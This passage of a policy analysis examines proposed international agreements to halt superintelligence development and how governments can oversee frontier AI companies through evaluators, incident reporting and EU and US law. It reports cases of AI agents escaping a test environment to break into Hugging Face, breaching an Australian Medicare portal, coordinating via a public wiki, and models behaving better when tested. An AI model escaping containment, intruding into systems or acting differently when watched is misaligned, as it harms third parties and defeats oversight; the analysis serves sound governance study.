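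This deals well with a medium-sized country that stays out, but it does not show that the agreement could work without a major power, and MIRI does not claim that it does. MIRI writes that the two leading countries would "necessarily" be key players, and its claim that outsiders could not make advanced chips assumes a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 would lie outside the agreement if only the United States and China joined, compared with 72 per cent if every country except the United States joined.

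Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They estimate that an American pause without China might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that both powers could nevertheless prefer to cooperate. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage must expect its rival to think the same, so racing for it raises the risk of war between them. It also raises the risks of losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy. The paper describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it could be confident that the other had stopped too. Good verification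 could provide much of that confidence, but cooperation also depends on both governments accepting how dangerous the race is. Bessent's argument in November that American laboratories must keep their lead suggests that Washington, at least, does not yet accept this.

### How a member could leave

A state could leave the MIRI agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines under supervision, and other members could still act against it afterwards. Scher and his co-authors say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A superpower seems unlikely to comply, since a government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake would want to keep its chips. Scher and his co-authors mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let each power permanently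 disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

Past treaty withdrawals suggest that penalties for leaving have limited effect, even on weak states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, after President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the country from protecting itself.

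Finke assumes that members can't switch off one another's AI and would comply mainly to protect their reputations, so he accepts that states will want a way to leave the agreement. He also assumes that American models would be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones when the agreement began. The size of this lead affects what the parties would ask for. If it were larger, he thinks, the leading country could put more weight on whether the risks had really fallen, and less on whether the test was easy to verify or had a precedent.

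Finke bases his four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre. If a member gave notice on the day an outsider started building one, Finke's rule would leave the member free to train a larger model when the data centre was finished. Under MIRI's rule, the member would have to wait another eight months, which is longer than the whole American lead. MIRI's drafters would answer that members should stop the outsider instead of racing it. The right notice period therefore depends on whether members can stop newcomers. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

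He also worries about how an agreement should end if it succeeds. None of the eight earlier agreements he reviewed includes goals that must be met before it lapses. The agreement he proposes would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which larger training runs would be safe. Those conditions would have to cover systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and serious damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

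This avoids asking governments to accept an open-ended ban, but a reluctant member could easily escape the limits by refusing to agree to any conditions until the five years had passed. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen group of members decide instead. He also warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse would use the last months to prepare for a burst of training.

### A coalition that starts without the major powers

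The other design is a coalition of middle powers to deter every state, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. No middle power can win a race to superintelligence or stop one on its own. If middle powers allied themselves with a superpower, they would have to hope that it respected their independence after it won, and the alliance would not protect them if it lost control of its own system.

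Coalition members could use rules on chips, training and research like those in the MIRI draft. They would first have to rewrite some of them, because under the MIRI text American and Chinese inspectors approve every monitored training run, and American and Chinese officials interview the researchers. The new part of the proposal is how it puts pressure on countries that have not joined.

The coalition's members would start by ending exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restricting imports of non-members' AI services. For this to work, countries that make things the superpowers cannot easily replace would have to take part, and members' own businesses would have to make sacrifices.

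The United States could respond to an embargo by continuing to use the chips it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its stock of AI chips would normally double each year and that better methods triple what it can do with each chip each year. Its effective capacity would grow sixfold a year. A complete embargo would stop the doubling but not the tripling, so capacity would reach nine times its starting level after two years instead of about fifteen months. In this example, two years of perfect enforcement would cause a delay of about nine months. The actual delay could be longer, because researchers also need chips to discover better methods, or shorter if the United States made more chips at home.

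Penalties would then rise as a country moved closer to superintelligence, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. To escalate in time, the coalition would have to know what American and Chinese laboratories were doing, but it would have no right to inspect them. A superpower could hide its most advanced work or decide to bear the cost of the penalties. Leaders who expected isolation to cost 5 per cent of national income a year for three years, and who saw a one in ten chance of lasting dominance, would continue if they valued that dominance at more than a year and a half of national income. This calculation leaves out the chance of a catastrophe, which the coalition would need them to take seriously.

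In extreme cases the coalition would treat AI development as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right to act first in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states have long disagreed about how far it covers attacks that have not happened yet. The military problem is more serious than the legal one, because most middle powers have no nuclear weapons and several rely on the United States to deter countries that do.

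A better-known version of this argument concerns great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states would forcibly prevent a rival from racing to superintelligence, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its power supply. China could at least threaten the United States with retaliation if such an attack led to war, but a coalition led by, say, Germany and Brazil could not. Cyberattacks would be more realistic than missiles for such a coalition, but the superpower could respond with cyberattacks of its own.

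The members would also agree in advance which research would trigger a penalty and what the penalty would be, so that all of them act at once and no single country takes the blame. That would make their threats clearer and spread the harm from any retaliation among them. But governments have yet to agree on the thresholds they discussed in Seoul. Even within the European Union, sanctions normally need the consent of every member government.

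A superpower could also concentrate its pressure on one member. Suppose Washington can impose tariff losses of 10 units on a coalition of ten countries and directs them all at one country. To share the burden equally, the other nine would each have to pay that country 1 unit. If they hesitated, Washington could offer to lift the tariffs if the country withdrew, then target another member. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. The coalition could probably withstand such pressure only if its leaders were convinced that an American or Chinese superintelligence would be a disaster for their own countries.

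No penalties would apply until the members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population. The delay is meant to let early members show their willingness without provoking a superpower while the group is weak. Like Kyoto's emissions threshold, the rule gives no named country a veto. The population condition is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20 per cent of the world's output but only about 10 per cent of its population. They would need India, or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A coalition could also meet both conditions without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, which would leave it with little control over chips.

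As the group grew, countries that stayed out would be hurt more. Eventually either superpower could badly damage the other by joining first and leaving it isolated. China might have more reason to join first, because a halt would prevent the American lead from growing. But if it did, Washington could easily see the coalition as a Chinese project, which would make American membership less likely and put more pressure on America's allies to leave.

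The proposal acknowledges that time is short. It says that diplomacy and trade might be enough if countries act early, but that even complete isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach.

### How much leverage middle powers have

Some middle powers control things that both superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML has the strongest position because no other company sells chipmaking machines as advanced as its best. But the machines rely on American technology, including a light source that ASML makes in San Diego. The United States has already used this dependence, together with diplomatic pressure, to persuade the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China. If the Netherlands tried to withhold them from American customers or from TSMC, the United States could withhold the American parts. This would hurt both sides and disrupt the production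 of new machines, but existing factories could run for some time.

Taiwan's factories are even more important in the short run, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is the government least able to impose an embargo on the United States. Most states also do not recognise Taiwan, which makes it harder for it to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would also need American cooperation.

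South Korea supplies much of the fast memory in AI chips, but American troops help defend it against North Korea. The United States also has its own memory producer, Micron, although replacing the Korean companies' output would take time. South Korea has recently moved closer to the United States on supply chains by joining the San Francisco Declaration.

The coalition's control over chokepoints in the chip supply chain would give it less leverage than it appears to. The United States and its allies already use the strongest chokepoints against China, so a new coalition could add less pressure there. The governments that control the chokepoints would risk their own security if they used them against the United States. MIRI's plan avoids this risk because the United States would use the chokepoints alongside its allies.

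Market size is a different kind of leverage. Woo, in *A new model for middle power activism amid in the US-China rivalry*, imagines a trade partnership so large that the United States and China would have to join or suffer from isolating themselves. His argument is about trade, where both countries would gain from joining. It also assumes that the combined economies of South-East Asia could equal those of the EU and Britain by 2045, and few people who worry about superintelligence think there is that much time. As with Nordhaus's climate club, access to a large market is more likely to win modest concessions, such as independent tests or incident reports, than a halt to superintelligence development.

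### The case against a coalition, and the alternatives

Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) is sceptical about middle-power coalitions in general and predicts that attempts to form them will produce "inertia and more chaos". It recommends that smaller states use their leverage in Washington more assertively while they wait for American politics to recover. For AI, how much harm waiting does depends on how quickly the technology advances, which the institute's argument does not address.

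Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has a more specific objection, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. He thinks domestic laws in middle powers never did much to constrain frontier developers and that using them to do so is now counterproductive. The EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically difficult. International agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign regulation of technology companies worked better when it attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. Middle powers are also losing ground because they absorb AI's disruption but capture few of its profits. Leicht concludes that they should concentrate on how people and businesses use AI models.

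The study's own findings support part of this. It looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited activities and incident reporting. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision on each, but only five had more than one on each. Almost every body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on what it found. Existing prohibitions also cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they cover the systems' capabilities. A ban on superintelligence would restrict capabilities, so most of these countries would have little existing law to build on.

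Schwab and colleagues nevertheless argue that middle powers can fill many of the gaps in their rules for models at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to forbid. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions already cover at least three of the subjects. They find that middle powers acting individually are not able to write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but can build the practical mechanisms that such treaties need. The coalition's supporters could accept that finding, since they argue for acting together. The study does not test whether these governments would accept the consequences of confronting the United States, and so far none of them has offered to.

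Other writers propose that middle powers bargain with a superpower instead of deterring it. Chatham House describes an option in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how fragile such a guarantee could be. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, also treats access to frontier AI as the most important source of strength. It recommends that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and build factories, robots and chip plants that advanced AI would need. Middle powers would then use that strength to get a commitment that a future superintelligence will refuse to crush them.

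Bargaining is more achievable than an embargo, because AI companies want customers and the United States wants allies against China. But it assumes that someone will build superintelligence and that the system will keep to the terms. The coalition's supporters doubt that anyone could control such a system. If they are right, better terms with Washington would not reduce the danger. A government's choice between bargaining and deterrence therefore depends largely on whether it fears a superpower that controls superintelligence more than a system that nobody controls.

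The two draft agreements share a goal but would need very different things from the same governments and companies.

| Needed from | Agreement led by the United States and China | Coalition started by middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Both join at the start, stop frontier training, accept each other's inspectors and enforce the ban elsewhere | Nothing at the start, but both must eventually prefer joining to isolation, and neither can break up the coalition first |
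| Other states | Chip-producing countries control exports, countries with many chips join, and all accept rules on which they have no vote | Countries with a fifth of world output and population join, chip producers among them, and keep up sanctions despite retaliation |
| Companies | Developers end large training runs and restricted research and show inspectors their code and data, while chip makers submit to tracking | ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers stop supplying non-members, and businesses in member countries manage with far less American and Chinese AI |

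## What depends on the companies that build frontier AI

Both draft agreements would require developers to open their records or give up sales. Even a much weaker arrangement needs developers' help, because they know what went wrong in their own tests, decide who sees unreleased models, employ many of the people who understand those models, and have influence with the governments that could regulate them.

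### What governments need from developers

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, a group of agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them with the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

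OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigate at its headquarters. METR's 91-page report gave the fullest account of the attack. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had only a few days there and could examine only the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth. A government that wanted to check either account would have needed OpenAI's records.

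The Australian government did not know that one of its systems had been breached until OpenAI told it. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, working on a research task about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using documents released to parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training records and had written it up internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

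The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and officials took nine to tell the prime minister's office. A law requiring developers to report within three days would have saved about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but said investigators would also ask why government systems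 had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Outsiders can sometimes piece an incident together themselves. Four researchers documented how thousands of OpenAI agents used a German wiki for software developers as their own noticeboard between May and July. They counted 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But most computer systems, unlike wikis, don't keep a public history of edits.

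Testing has a similar problem. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but a model can do damage earlier, while only its developer is using it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during development. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its systems, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

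Developers can give outsiders this kind of access when they want to. For a risk assessment that METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information, although METR had no legal power to demand either. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

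Searching for incidents also takes more staff and computing power than most public bodies have. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for past misbehaviour, using about 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age. Australia's AI Safety Institute opened only in early 2026.

AI companies' influence on their own governments is harder to measure. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Companies and their executives also spend on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a group that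 raised more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. California still sued OpenAI, so the industry's money does not guarantee that a government won't act against it.

### How well companies have kept their promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

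By late 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, and none of the twelve was Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, had made separate pledges in December 2024 through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and disclose more about how their systems work, but they did not promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous.

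In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed marking scheme to score sixteen companies on an earlier set of such promises, the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check these promises than that companies have broken them.

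Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues examined the twelve Seoul frameworks later that year. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion could have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have improved considerably by copying one another. Few companies had said what level of capability would make them pause.

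This second study grades companies' written plans, and a company with a poor plan may still act carefully. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute also tried to grade what companies do in practice. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, C+, while the three Chinese companies it covered received D or D−. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and relied partly on companies' replies to a questionnaire, so its grades are less precise than they look.

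Scores can't show whether a company would stop training a model if stopping became expensive. From 2023, Anthropic's policy was to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. Anthropic revised that policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version dropped the unconditional pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

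The reasoning is that a company that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence while its rivals continue, and that if the more careful companies fall behind, the least careful one sets the pace of development. OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

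If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would ever have to pause, since only one can be well ahead of the rest. If several companies were approaching a dangerous capability in a close race, none would have to. The Seoul promise not to develop an unacceptably risky model has no exception for competition, but no government can penalise a company that breaks it.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, one team's visible commitment to full safety made its rival more careful, which gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument. But a real developer that paused might run out of money before its example had any good effect on its rivals.

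### What followed the calls to slow down

In 2026 people inside the industry began to call for a joint answer to this problem, including in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

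Evaluators could tell each company, and eventually each government, whether others were keeping to an agreement. That information would not slow anyone down by itself, but few would risk slowing down first without it.

A month later, Anthropic reported progress in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or, in most cases, the design of the models. METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators at the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

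On 16 November, OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. They are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only, unless Apollo first involves OpenAI |
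| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, and OpenAI can't demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the company can cut | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| If evaluators think the cuts go too far | They can say so publicly | They can explain how the cuts affect their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)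 reports that she thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

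Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. METR will at least set its own priorities within its assessment of OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Companies may also have had political reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord has four layers: companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent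 committee of the board receives the results. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

No court can enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose an evaluator and a method that suit it. The administration had taken a somewhat firmer approach in June, when Trump ordered a scheme, also voluntary, for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

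On 3 December officials and companies met again and set deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee "will aim" to hold a review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has failed to act, but none had passed by early December.

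Most of the visible progress has therefore been on Amodei's first step. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards and good practice, but its published terms do not cover the pace of development. On his third step, the US-China dialogue has not produced a limit that would let an American company slow down without worrying about Chinese competitors.

### How far European law reaches

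The European Union can impose duties on AI companies without their consent. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max both exceed it.

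Companies that build these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

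Independent experts drafted a code of practice after consulting companies and others. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Meta must still show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, so a company's willingness affects how it complies more than whether it has to comply.

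The Commission has started carefully, with a first round of requests for information that its AI Office sent in late August. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were less simple than the title suggests.

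In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Anthropic had found three cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

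European law may already have affected what companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before they made the summer's incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so at the end of July, just before the law's enforcement powers took effect. Australia had no such law and did not hear about the breach of its own portal until September. The cases differ in other ways, since OpenAI found the Australian breach only in a later review of old records, but companies probably respond sooner to a regulator that will soon be able to fine them.

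The act has three important gaps, and the 2026 incidents fall into one of them. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so many lawyers think the act doesn't cover the attack, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest law covers a dangerous model only after the period when outside evaluators most want to see it.

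A company might also use a model only internally, for instance to write software or help design the next model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such a model may still fall under the act. The act's preamble can be read either way. It says the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that serve no outside customer and affect nobody's rights, but that they should always apply to models with systemic risk.

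Finally, a company can keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that handle images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 100 in profit worldwide, of which 20 comes from Europe. It will accept a European testing rule that costs it 2, but not a limit on training that costs it 30, because leaving Europe would cost it only 20. As with Nordhaus's climate clubs, the threat of losing market access can therefore make a company accept costs only up to roughly what that market is worth to it.

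If an AI company leaves the European market, Europeans are still at risk from its models. The agents that took over the German wiki reached it over the internet, and a European sales ban on the underlying model would not have stopped them.

### Law inside the United States

American states can regulate the developers more directly, because the companies' offices, staff and many of their data centres are in the United States. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, some of which the European act may miss. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that exposes some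 files might not count. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress who wants a federal law, complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

Illinois has instead chosen a law that provides for audits. The White House Accord also includes outside auditors, but signatories can delay, narrow or drop an audit without breaking any law. An audit required by state law is harder to avoid, and an audit of a company's practices can examine work that never leads to a product. A developer could in theory keep its models out of Illinois, as Meta kept its models out of Europe, but withdrawing from one American state while selling in the others would be awkward and would do little to shield the developer from the state's courts.

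California has meanwhile used much older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's rules on unfair business practices. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

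The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents in the complaint, OpenAI Group would owe $200,000. That is less than it says it spends in a day searching its records, but a court could count many more violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fine, and no European or Australian authority could obtain such an order as easily.

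State laws can also be overturned. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a weaker federal law. An international agreement that relied on Illinois or California to regulate American developers would depend on the federal government leaving those states' laws in place.

### Whether law can do without cooperation

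The evidence largely supports the view that company buy-in matters mainly where the host government will not legislate. The American government made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 without asking for its support, and Meta has to obey European law despite rejecting the code. Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots and have them assessed before release, so it does not depend on developers' voluntary pledges to control what they launch. But its assessments concentrate on political content and other unlawful output, and registration protects against catastrophic misuse only if officials test for it.

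Countries that don't host frontier AI companies have less control over them. However strict Australia made its reporting law, it would still need OpenAI to look for incidents on computers in the United States. Australian ministers plan AI safety legislation for 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. Australian security agencies have also suggested letting frontier companies train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence" over them. That might give Australia some of the jurisdiction it lacks, but it would have to attract the companies first.

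Even a host government cannot make a company report problems it has not looked for. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office how often it had lost control of agents during testing. A company that searches thoroughly for such incidents may therefore supply evidence against itself and appear less safe than one that searches little.

Depending on their size, penalties can encourage companies to report incidents or to hide them. Suppose a company expects to pay F for an incident it reports. If it hides the incident, it pays G if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. Reporting is cheaper on average only if F is less than qG. If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than ten times the penalty for the incident itself. The ratio would have to be higher still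 for a breach like the Medicare one, which might never have been discovered. These penalties work only for incidents the company knows about, so the law also needs to require monitoring and let someone outside the company check it.

Governments can more easily make a rule binding without companies' consent than carry it out without their help. Chemical companies were legally required to accept inspections under the chemical weapons ban, but they had also spent years making those inspections workable. AI companies would probably have to do similar work for any agreement that involves inspecting models during training.

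Critics object that relying on this help lets companies write the rules, and there is good evidence that they already write some. Each company that made the Seoul commitments sets its own thresholds, and California's law largely holds developers to frameworks they wrote themselves. OpenAI decided which week METR could investigate. The signatories of the White House Accord will develop industry standards together, and according to its text, governments may later put such measures into law. Microsoft, smaller developers and the public have no comparable place in those meetings.

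Apollo Research has a direct interest in this question because it depends on companies for access. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public. Companies would still choose their own claims unless a government specified which ones they must make. For example, a company could offer to prove that its monitors cover most internal use without mentioning the use they miss.

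Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not be invited back, and the next company might choose a more lenient one. The right to publish without permission reduces the pressure to soften findings but does not remove it.

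Governments can use what companies know without giving them the final say. A company can explain which records exist, what a check would cost and which secrets it would expose. The government can choose the thresholds, appoint the evaluators and decide what happens when a model fails. The European code comes fairly close to this, since independent experts drafted it with companies' advice and the Commission enforces the law behind it. A middle power can adopt the same division of work at home, but it still depends on the company or the company's host government when a model is trained abroad and never sold in the middle power's market.
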